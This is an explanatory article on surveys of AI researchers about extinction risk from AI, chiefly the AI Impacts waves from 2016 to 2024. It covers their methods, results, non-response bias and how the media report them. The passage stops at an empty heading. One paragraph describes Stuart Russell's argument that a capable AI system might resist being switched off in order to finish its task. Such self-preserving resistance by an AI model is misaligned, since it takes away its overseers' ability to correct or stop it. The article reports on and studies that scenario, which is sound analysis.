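# Expert opinion on existential risk from AI: surveys, panels and reports, and how they are communicated

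## What a claim about expert opinion on AI risk contains

For about a decade, researchers have asked scientists who work on artificial intelligence (AI), forecasters and other specialists how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a disaster on a similar scale. The concern is that future systems may become far more capable than people and act on goals that nobody intended, or that people may use such systems to build weapons or seize power. No such event has happened, so nobody can calculate a rate from past cases. The only answers available are opinions, given in surveys, panel ratings, signed statements, individual guesses and long committee reports. Journalists and campaigners often quote these opinions, usually as a single percentage.

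A typical claim about expert opinion on AI risk is Gizmodo's January 2024 headline, *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. It referred to a survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences, run by AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. Other headlines about the survey were similar, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. To understand the claim, a reader also needs to know who answered, how many of those invited did so, what outcome they were judging, by when, on what assumptions, and how their answers were combined into one figure.

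### What the headline leaves out

"Researchers" could mean almost anyone. Here it means people who had recently published at five AI conferences or in one journal, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). They were not specialists in extinction, and the survey did not select them for their forecasting record. Other stories rely on a single person. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, from September 2026, takes its figure from a social media post by one employee of the AI company Anthropic.

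The number of people surveyed is easy to get wrong, even in the body of an article. Gizmodo reports that the survey "asked" 2,778 scientists, but Grace and colleagues invited about 20,000, and 2,778 answered. The difference matters because people who ignore an invitation may hold different views from people who accept it. The 2,778 respondents also didn't all see the same questions, since the survey gave many questions only to random subsets of them.

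The outcome in the survey question was "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the headline mentions only human extinction. Gizmodo's opening sentence also mentions AI becoming "uncontrollable", which only some respondents were asked about, in a separate version of the question. One version set a limit of 100 years and the others set none, so a reader of the headline cannot tell whether the 5% refers to this century or to all of future time. Someone who expects a 5% chance by 2035 has a very different view from someone who expects a 5% chance over all of future time.

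Assumptions are the hardest part to see from outside. For another question in the same survey, respondents had to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected in Scientific American that not every researcher takes this for granted. His objection matters because the assumption can change a respondent's answer even when her beliefs stay the same. Suppose she gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving this century, thinks that AI could cause extinction this century only if HLMI does arrive, and puts the chance of extinction at 4% in that case. Her answer is 2% (0.5 × 4%) without the assumption and 4% with it.

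Some studies ask experts to rate the same risk under more than one assumption. In a panel study by MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, experts rated each risk twice, once assuming that current trends continue and once assuming that people adopt reasonable, cost-effective countermeasures. *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the study's press release on GlobeNewswire, gives both sets of results, and a headline writer has to choose which to report.

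Small changes to a question's wording or format can also affect the answers. The organisers of a public event at Harvard reused the AI Impacts question, but added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded" and replaced the blank for a number with ranges to tick. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists both changes, the date and the self-selected audience among the likely reasons its figures differ from those in the AI Impacts survey.

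### Extinction, disempowerment and catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early and widely used definition of existential risk. In *Existential Risks*, he defines it as a risk where a bad outcome would either destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He contrasts this with horrible disasters from which humanity could eventually recover, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons.

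Greaves (2023) writes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that it is "not completely clear" what the notion of existential catastrophe amounts to. One dispute she surveys is whether to define such a catastrophe by what actually follows it or by the prospects at the time. If a collapse left humanity a one-in-a-hundred chance of recovery and humanity then recovered, the collapse would not be an existential catastrophe under the first definition but could be one under the second.

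In discussions of AI, existential risk usually means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Extinction is the narrower and clearer term, meaning that no living humans remain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses this strict sense, so an outcome with even a small surviving population does not count as extinction. In severe disempowerment, people remain alive, perhaps in large numbers, but have permanently lost any meaningful influence over events. This can begin without a sudden disaster. The same paper also lists irreversible collapse of civilisation as an endpoint, and distinguishes all three from disasters that humanity could recover from.

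Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her question combines extinction with disempowerment because she wanted to cover scenarios that are effectively the end of humanity, even if some people survive. She acknowledges that nobody can tell from the answers how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, and that the shorthand "risk of extinction" can mislead, partly because the word "extinction" may bring a different set of causes to mind.

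The meaning of "catastrophe" varies between studies, so a percentage can't be interpreted without the study's definition. In the MIT FutureTech study, an outcome was catastrophic if it involved more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm. Outcomes of that size are grave, but humanity has survived many of them. A million deaths is roughly one in 8,000 people alive, and Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage by the usual estimates.

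The informal term P(doom), a person's own probability of an AI disaster, is also ambiguous. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" may mean existential catastrophe, human extinction or permanent disempowerment, depending on the speaker. Yet the same passage calls an average from the 2023 AI Impacts survey an "extinction risk", although the survey question also covered disempowerment.

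The probability a respondent gives can vary widely depending on which outcomes the question covers. A hypothetical respondent, asked about AI and this century, might divide her probability among five outcomes that do not overlap: 2% for extinction, 5% for survival with permanent disempowerment, 1% for survival after a permanent collapse of civilisation, 12% for a recoverable disaster that kills more than a million people, and 80% for none of these.

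| What the question asks about | What she adds up | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2 | 2% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment | 2 + 5 | 7% |
| Existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense | 2 + 5 + 1 | 8% |
| Catastrophe, with the bar at a million deaths or comparable harm | 2 + 5 + 1 + 12 | 20% |

Her views are the same in every row. The figures rise because the definition widens, and a broader outcome cannot be less likely than a narrower one it contains. Her 7% could become 8% if she decided that survivors of a permanent collapse count as "disempowered". A newspaper could truthfully report that she sees a 2% chance of extinction from AI or a 20% chance of catastrophe. Readers who took the two words as synonyms would think the figures came from different experts.

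### Median, mean and share

A claim about a group's opinion involves another choice. In an invented example, ten researchers put the probability that AI will cause extinction or severe disempowerment at 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%.

The median is the middle answer. With ten answers, it lies halfway between the fifth and the sixth, which are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The mean is the average. The answers add up to 163, and dividing by ten gives 16.3%. The share is the fraction of people who answered at or above a given value. Four of the ten said 10% or more, so that share is 40%.

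All three summaries are true, but they make different headlines. "Typical researcher sees 5% risk from AI" makes the danger sound remote. "Researchers put average risk at 16%" gives odds close to those of rolling a six with a die. "Four in ten researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance" draws attention more to how many researchers are worried than to how worried they are.

Extreme answers also affect some summaries more than others. The person who said 80% accounts for almost half of the total of 163. If that person had said 20%, the mean would drop to 10.3%, while the median and the share would not change. This sensitivity doesn't make the mean a worse measure, because it reflects the fact that somebody is very alarmed, which the median does not. But a reader who sees only the mean cannot tell whether ten people are moderately concerned or two are extremely worried.

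The share of respondents reported depends on the cut-off. In this group, 60% said at least 5%, 40% said at least 10%, and 20% said at least 25%. The wording at the boundary also matters, because people tend to give round numbers when asked for a probability. Here the share falls from 40% for "10% or more" to 30% for "more than 10%", because one person answered exactly 10%. Grace and colleagues use both phrasings for the same set of results.

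No single figure conveys how much these ten people disagree. Only two said 5%. Two think the outcome will not happen, and one thinks it probably will. The medians of the lower and upper halves of their answers are 1% and 20%, and a report that included both would give readers much more information than "researchers say 5%".

### Belief, reliability and communication

A headline like Gizmodo's also conflates a report of what researchers believe with a claim about the world. What experts believe is a factual question that a survey with good sampling and clear wording can answer. Whether they are likely to be right depends on how good they are at this sort of prediction. What to tell the public is a separate question that involves values and how the wording affects an audience.

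The Scientific American article presents critics' complaints about the survey side by side, but they concern different ones of these points. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, questioned whether the answers show what the field believes, because she suspected that people with little e-mail to answer, or a strong wish to make themselves heard, were more likely to reply. Dietterich questioned the answers' reliability, because he doubted that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis before they answer. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part in the survey and regretted it, was chiefly concerned with the public effect of vague talk of extinction, which he called a smokescreen that hides more urgent problems. Dietterich's and van Erven's objections would both stand even if every AI researcher had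 taken part.

Grace and colleagues write that their survey respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and that their predictions are no "reliable guide to objective truth". Gizmodo quotes that caution, but two paragraphs below a headline that most readers will have taken as a forecast. The Hungarian business site Portfolio explains in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that such figures are expert estimates of an unprecedented risk, not calculations from measured frequencies.

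Expert beliefs can be worth knowing even if they make poor forecasts. Grace argues in the FAQ that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. If that were true, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured. A survey can refute this assumption even if none of its predictions are accurate. This is a sound argument for running surveys and for looking into the danger more closely, but it does not support any particular percentage, and Grace advises against acting on the exact numbers.

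Getting from what experts believe to what should be done takes more steps than a report usually spells out. Neil Thompson, a co-author of the MIT FutureTech study, called its findings "a call to arms for those building and governing AI" and compared the ratings with the risks tolerated in nuclear power and aviation. His conclusion follows only if the panel's ratings are roughly correct and society should apply the same limits to AI. He may be right about both, but the ratings show only what the panel thought.

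### Kinds of evidence

Expert opinion on AI risk reaches the public in five main forms. An open letter collects signatures under a shared text. One example is the 22-word statement of 2023 on "the risk of extinction from AI", which gives no probability. Cristianini, in *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?*, wanted it to be more specific. A personal estimate is one person's figure, such as the one Evan Hubinger of Anthropic posted in September 2026. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* makes clear that this was his own view and not the company's. In an assessment report, such as the International AI Safety Report, a commissioned group of specialists reviews existing research and explains, mostly in words, what it supports. In a panel, a chosen group answers questions more than once. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes one way to do this, the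 Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, see their peers' reasoning, and revise their answers. A survey puts a fixed set of questions to a large, defined population, as AI Impacts did in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

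## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and her collaborators first ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016 and repeated it in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions, so readers can compare results across waves. Only part of the questionnaire concerns risk. Respondents also estimate when AI will manage dozens of specific tasks and how fast technology will advance once machines match people, and they say what pace of progress they would prefer. The papers on the 2016 and 2023 surveys were both formally published, the second more than a year after its preprint.

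### How AI Impacts runs the survey

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts drew up an invitation list of people who had published the year before at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. Most machine-learning research appears at conferences, and these are among the most prestigious. The 2016 and 2022 waves drew on only two of them, NeurIPS and ICML. Since publication is the only criterion, nobody at AI Impacts has to judge who counts as an expert, and a student with one co-authored paper gets the same invitation as a famous professor.

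In 2023 AI Impacts found e-mail addresses for 20,066 people, 92% of its list, and put them in random order. To test whether payment would raise the response rate, it offered money to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003. After comparing the results, it decided to offer everyone $50, as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity, depending on the country.

Each author receives an individual e-mail that does not mention risk. In 2023 the e-mail gave the topic as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts keeps the invitation vague so that people don't decide whether to take part based on their views about AI disasters. The e-mail does link to earlier surveys, however, and critics doubt that such precautions are enough. AI Impacts also announces the survey in advance and sends several reminders. In 2022, 8–9% of the people who received its trial invitations had replied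 before the reminders, and about 17% had replied after them.

AI Impacts tests whether people understand the questions as intended by having test respondents explain aloud, as they take the survey, what they think each question means and how they reach their answer. The test respondents for the questions it added in 2023 included computer science graduate students.

AI Impacts assigns questions to respondents at random, and most questions go to between 5% and 50% of them. In 2023, for example, each person considered four of 39 tasks that AI might perform, which produced about 250 estimates per task. This lets AI Impacts ask far more questions than one person could answer in 15 minutes, and test different wordings on comparable groups.

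Some questions have only a few hundred answers because they were shown to a random subset of respondents, not because most people skipped them. In 2023, an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the last page. A random subset still reflects the views of respondents as a whole, but its smaller size leaves more room for chance variation.

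| Wave | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | about 4,270 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 20,066 | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |

The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and the 2024 figures come from Portfolio. The response rate has fallen with every wave, though the drop from 2023 to 2024 was probably slightly smaller than the table shows. AI Impacts calculated the 2023 rate from the 18,459 addresses that worked, whereas the 2024 rate appears to be based on all addresses. Using all 20,066 addresses for 2023 would give a rate of 14%.

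The 2024 total of 2,052 respondents includes people AI Impacts had invited by mistake. It removed them, almost a quarter of the total, before the analysis, leaving 1,580. The 2023 wave had 2,778 respondents, so the organisation's website is wrong to describe the 2024 wave as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

### The questions about extinction

Human extinction comes up in two kinds of question, and nearly every respondent answers one of each. The first concerns the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It begins: "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." Respondents then say how positive or negative they expect its overall impact on humanity to be "in the long run", by dividing 100% among five outcomes. According to the 2016 wording, which *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reproduces, the best outcome is "extremely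 good", with fast-growing human flourishing as an example, and the worst is "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example. The three in between are good on balance, roughly neutral and bad on balance.

Extinction is only an example of the worst outcome, so a respondent who considers a permanent worldwide dictatorship extremely bad can count that as well. Because the five answers have to add up to 100%, putting more on the worst outcome means putting less on the others.

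In the second kind of question, respondents give a single probability for extinction or severe disempowerment. AI Impacts uses three versions and assigns one to each person at random. The general version asks for the probability that "future AI advances" cause this outcome, at any time and in any way. The loss-of-control version replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", which excludes, for example, a war in which people deliberately use AI weapons that work as intended. The third version, new in 2023, adds "within the next 100 years" to the general one. About half of the 2023 respondents saw the general version, and about a quarter saw each of the others.

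If AI escapes human control and wipes out humanity, or AI advances do so in the next 100 years, then AI advances have caused human extinction. A consistent respondent should therefore give the general version a figure at least as high as those for the other two.

### Results on extinction and disempowerment

AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The risk figures for this wave come from press and blog accounts of the paper. Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% on the general version of the question. Across all three versions, 1,489 people answered, and the mean was 18.2%. Of them, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

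The median for the general version rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, so a headline writer could truthfully report that it doubled in 14 months. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. Medians can jump like this when people favour round numbers. If many respondents say 5%, many say 10% and few say anything in between, a few changed answers can move the median from one to the other. In the combined 2024 results, just over half of respondents gave 10% or more. If two in every hundred had said 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

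The table sets out the main results of all four waves, with a dash where the available accounts give no figure.

| Wave | Question | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | General version | 10% | 18.3% | – |
| 2024 | All three versions together | – | 18.2% | 51% |
| 2023 | General version | 5% | 16.2% | – |
| 2023 | Loss of control | 10% | 19.4% | – |
| 2023 | Within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | – |
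| 2023 | Lowest and highest of the three versions | 5%, 10% | 14.4%, 19.4% | 41.2%, 51.4% |
| 2023 | "Extremely bad" outcome of HLMI | 5% | 9% | 37.8% |
| 2022 | General version | 5% | – | – |
| 2022 | Loss of control | 10% | – | – |
| 2022 | "Extremely bad" outcome of HLMI | 5% | – | 48% |
| 2016 | "Extremely bad" outcome of HLMI | 5% | – | – |

The often-repeated statement that between 38% and 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of something like extinction uses the lowest and highest shares across both kinds of question in the 2023 survey. *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton 2024) quotes a passage in which Grace and colleagues describe the shares for the three versions as the proportions of people who answered "greater than" 10%. This must be a mistake for "at least", because if 51.4% of a group had answered more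 than 10%, the group's median would have been above 10%, and none of the medians was.

The 2023 medians are also inconsistent. The median was 10% among people asked only about loss of control but 5% among those asked about every way AI might cause the outcome, although the more general question should get a figure at least as high. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But AI Impacts assigned the versions at random to groups of at least several hundred people, and the 2022 medians show the same pattern, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Mentioning loss of control may make respondents think of a scenario they would otherwise overlook.

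AI Impacts draws a cautious conclusion from the three versions. If one group thinks the risk is at least 5% within a century, another thinks it is at least 5% through loss of control, and a third says 5% without conditions, then researchers in general must put the overall risk at 5% or more. This is a reasonable lower bound, but the argument works only for the lowest figure that all the groups share. Applied to the loss-of-control group alone, it would put the overall risk at 10% or more, and the people who answered the general question in 2023 did not put it that high.

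There is a similar gap between answers to the two kinds of question. In 2023 respondents gave a mean probability of 9% to extremely bad outcomes of HLMI, but 16.2% to extinction or severe disempowerment on the general version. One would expect the first figure to be higher, since assuming that HLMI will exist should, if anything, make AI disasters more likely. Perhaps it was lower because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, or perhaps some people regard a disempowered but comfortable humanity as less than "extremely bad". The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

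The "extremely bad" question is the only one of the four that AI Impacts has used since 2016, and the median answer was 5% in each of the first three waves. The share of respondents who put the probability of that outcome at 10% or more fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. The 2023 wave covered six venues instead of two, so the drop may partly reflect a different mix of researchers. The surveys up to 2023 do not show a steady rise in researchers' alarm.

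### How far respondents disagree

Researchers' answers varied widely around the median of 10%. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of the 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%. So about a quarter of respondents put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at 1% or less, and about a quarter put it at 25% or more, with some as high as 100%.

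Respondents gave very different probabilities, and one at the upper quartile considers the outcome 25 times as likely as one at the lower quartile. But large majorities gave the same kind of answer to some other questions, so Hanania's conclusion that the field "can't agree on anything" is fair for the probabilities but too sweeping for the survey as a whole.

Many respondents take both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes of HLMI seriously. In 2023, 68.3% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. A headline that divides respondents into one camp expecting paradise and another expecting ruin would misrepresent many of them.

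In the 2023 survey, researchers with long experience were somewhat less concerned than respondents overall. Among those who had worked in their field for 20 years or more, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. The gap was even smaller for other measures of seniority. Among researchers with at least 10,000 citations, for example, the share was 56.3%.

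### The probability of good outcomes

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts received 2,704 responses to a question about the probabilities of five outcomes. Stories about the survey concentrated on the smallest of the five figures, the 5% for extremely bad outcomes.

| Long-run impact of HLMI, 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 23% |
| Good on balance | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
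| Bad on balance | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 9% |

On average, respondents gave 52% to the two good outcomes together and 27% to the two bad ones. The median probability for an extremely good outcome was about twice that for an extremely bad one, and the mean was two and a half times as high. The same data used in stories about extinction could have supported a story that researchers expect AI to turn out well.

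Neither story would be complete, because someone can expect a technology to be good for humanity and still find a 9% chance of disaster intolerable, much as a passenger would refuse to board an aircraft with a 91% chance of landing safely. The researchers expect more good than harm, but that does not settle how much risk is worth taking for the benefits, and AI Impacts did not ask them about this.

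### Safety research, pace and other worries

Respondents agree more about safety research than about probabilities. In 2024, 72% wanted society to give it more or much more priority, according to Portfolio. In 2023, 70% did, while 22% were content with the current level and 8% wanted less. The survey defines safety research as any work that mainly aims to reduce the risks of AI. Its examples include finding biases in AI models and making their decisions easier to understand, as well as studying long-term existential risks, so these majorities do not show that researchers want more work on extinction in particular.

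The 2023 survey also presented an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system might pursue goals that do not quite match human values, and might resist being switched off because it could not then complete its task. Of 1,322 respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 14% said it was unimportant or not a real problem. Many who saw a serious problem evidently did not think it had to come first today. When AI Impacts asked how valuable it is to work on the problem now, compared with other problems in AI, about 31% said it was more valuable, 30% said less, and 39% said about the same.

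Respondents are also divided over whether AI should develop more slowly. Asked what worldwide rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% of the 2024 respondents chose a faster rate, 34% a slower one and 29% the current speed. The proportion who chose "much slower" rose from 5% to 9% in a year. The survey is not good evidence that researchers in general want a slowdown, because just as many favored faster progress.

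When respondents rated a list of dangers over the next 30 years, they worried most about familiar ones. In 2024, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making it easier to spread false information, and 77% in large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% expressed the same level of concern about dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and growing inequality. The figure was 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Presenting extinction as researchers' main fear about AI is therefore misleading, even though about half of them give extinction or severe disempowerment a chance of 10% or more.

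### When respondents expect human-level machines

The surveys' forecasts of when HLMI will arrive have attracted almost as much attention as their risk figures. In the 2024 wave, respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that HLMI would exist by 2042. The corresponding date was 2047 in the 2023 wave and 2060 in the 2022 wave.

The group's date for HLMI is calculated from an average, so it can be a year that no respondent named. In 2023, half of the people who received the question gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the chance that it would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, to show how that person's probability of HLMI rises over time, and then averaged the curves. The group's date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. For example, if one person gives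 HLMI a 90% chance of existing by 2047, another 50% and a third 10%, the average is 50%, so the date for these three people is 2047.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. Differences of a year or so between published dates, such as Portfolio's 2059 and AI Impacts' 2060 for the 2022 wave, therefore mean little.

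Some respondents instead received a question about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. For the 2016 survey, the table's date for full automation is 2016 plus the 122 years that respondents gave.

| Wave | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labour by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
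| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and another five by the end of 2024. Portfolio describes the whole change as a fall in the expected wait from 45 years to 18. That is correct, but eight of those 27 years are the time that passed between the first survey and the last, and the forecast date moved only 19 years earlier.

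The gap between the two columns is harder to explain. In 2024, respondents put full automation 56 years later than HLMI. But an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation. Slow adoption should not account for the difference, because both definitions concern what machines could do, not whether employers would use them. The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, although they think the different definitions and wording may contribute. A news story about when researchers expect machines to overtake people could therefore report either 2042 or 2098 from the same survey.

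Many respondents also doubt that HLMI would quickly lead to something far more powerful. In 2023, the median answer was a 10% chance that machines vastly better than people at all professions would exist within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance that they would exist within 30 years. Only 29% thought it likely that AI systems doing nearly all research and development would speed up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years, while 47% thought it unlikely.

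## Whether the survey answers represent what researchers believe

In 2023 AI Impacts reached 18,459 researchers by e-mail, and 2,778 of them took its survey. Critics ask whether those who responded think differently from those who did not, and whether the respondents' numbers can be taken at face value. Katja Grace has answered most of the objections, at greatest length in the methodology FAQ on the AI Impacts blog. Her replies are strongest on the objection that people skipped questions and weakest on how much the answers depend on a question's format.

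### Researchers who did not reply

Suppose that 15% of the people invited to a survey reply, and 40% of those who reply put the risk at 10% or more. They make up 6% of everyone invited (0.15 × 0.40). If none of the people who didn't reply share this view, the true share among everyone invited is 6%. If all of them do, it is 91% (6% + 85%). AI Impacts could not narrow this range by inviting ten times as many people if the response rate stayed at 15%.

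Both extremes are far-fetched, but even a moderate difference in willingness to reply can distort the result. For example, if a quarter of all researchers would put the risk at 10% or more, and 24% of them take the survey but only 12% of everyone else does, the overall response rate is 15%, and 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. Anyone looking only at the answers would overestimate the number of worried researchers by more than half.

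A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a large survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and suggests a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025 got 4%. But these comparisons only show that other surveys also get no answer from most of the people they contact, whose views may differ from those of the people who respond.

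One way to address non-response is to contact the non-respondents again, though few of them will reply the second time either. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried this after surveying AI specialists in 2012 and 2013. They picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal e-mail to reply, as they report in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). Three did. Their forecasts did not suggest that non-respondents expected human-level machines later than respondents did, but three people are too few to support a conclusion. A conference speaker whom Müller and Bostrom had invited told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." A follow-up most needs answers from people like him, but they probably won't reply to it either.

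AI Impacts therefore relies on indirect evidence, such as the fact that its invitation does not mention risk. Recipients could still recognise the names or affiliations of the people running the survey. In 2022 Grace tried different combinations of logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. She saw no systematic effect on the response rate, but acknowledges in the AI Impacts FAQ that this was not a careful experiment.

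Some people saw questions before deciding whether to take part. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Even if all 492 thought the risk was zero, including them would lower the share who gave a probability of 10% or more on the general version of the extinction question only from 47% to 40%.

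AI Impacts also looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The table combines these participation figures with the differences in opinion that Grace and colleagues report.

| Group | Participation | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Same median risk as academics, 5% |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad |
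| Researchers with 1,000 or more citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average | 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, against 57.8% of everyone |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average | Median risk of 10% among those who studied there, against 5% in Europe and North America |

Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who ignored her own invitation, was right to suspect that busy senior people reply less often. Correcting for this would hardly change the results, though, and correcting for the shortage of respondents from Asia would raise the risk figures. These corrections account for people's careers and backgrounds, but not their opinions. Two professors of the same age, country and citation count can disagree completely about whether AI could destroy humanity, and the one who finds the idea silly may be less likely to respond.

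Grace's best evidence comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. Those who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, the same as respondents overall. They are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey to promote a view on something they had barely thought about. The median was 9% among people who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal", but they are not the reason the overall median is as high as 5%.

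A table in the journal paper seems to show a much larger gap between these groups: 71% of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The next table gives both groups a median of 5% for the same outcomes, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The 71% is probably the mistake, because if it were correct, only about 20 of the roughly 970 remaining respondents could have given extremely bad outcomes a probability of 10% or more.

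Other answers also suggest that alarmed researchers do not dominate the sample. Of 671 respondents, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI are due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. The respondents also answered very differently from an audience attracted by the topic itself. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people at the public event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on a slightly altered version of the question. The mean among the AI researchers was 16.2%. Self-selection probably accounts for much of the difference.

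All this is good evidence against an excess of worried respondents, but much weaker evidence against a shortage of dismissive ones, because people who have never considered a danger differ from those who have considered it and find it ridiculous. Thomas Dietterich, a critic of the survey, told Scientific American that he read the 2023 questions and then declined to take part. A separate survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. If these experts are less likely to reply, the AI Impacts figures are too high.

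In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain their decision. Twelve did so, and two of them objected to the effects they expected such research to have, such as attention going to long-term risks instead of systemic problems. Grace mentions 10% as a rough figure for how many non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, though she thinks that is too high. If it were right, and all of those people would have answered zero, a share of 40% among respondents would correspond to about 37% of everyone invited. This offers little reassurance, because it rests on twelve replies, all from people willing to explain why they had not taken part.

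Grace considers it highly implausible that motivated respondents produce the 5% median, and her evidence supports this. The median could still be too high if many sceptics don't respond. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at least a 5% chance. If those people were twice as likely as others to take the survey, the share among all researchers would be about 41%, and their median would be below 5%. No one has shown or ruled out a bias of that size. The survey is much stronger evidence that a sizeable minority of researchers see a serious risk. Even if people who say 10% or more were three times as likely as others to respond, a 40% share among respondents would mean that 18% of all those invited hold that view.

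### Questions that people seemed to skip

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts assigned each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. Grace and colleagues report 1,321 answers to the general version, 661 to the version about loss of control and 655 to the version with a 100-year limit. Together, the three versions received 2,637 answers, or 95% of the 2,778 respondents. Comparing only the 655 answers with the total can give the false impression that three-quarters of respondents refused to answer.

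Randomly splitting respondents between versions of the question adds only a little chance variation. In a group of 655, the share answering 10% or more could easily be about four percentage points higher or lower than if AI Impacts had asked every respondent the same version.

Researchers who found talk of extinction absurd may also have quit the survey partway through, leaving a more concerned group to finish it. Grace points out that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. She also calculates that the median answer for 2023 would still be 5% in a worst case where the least concerned 5% of people left before the end and the least concerned 5% of those remaining skipped the last extinction question.

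The low dropout rate that Grace cites answers the objection for 2023, but not for 2022, when only 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished the survey. The 2022 answers on extinction closely match those from 2023, which makes a large distortion less likely.

### Percentages and odds

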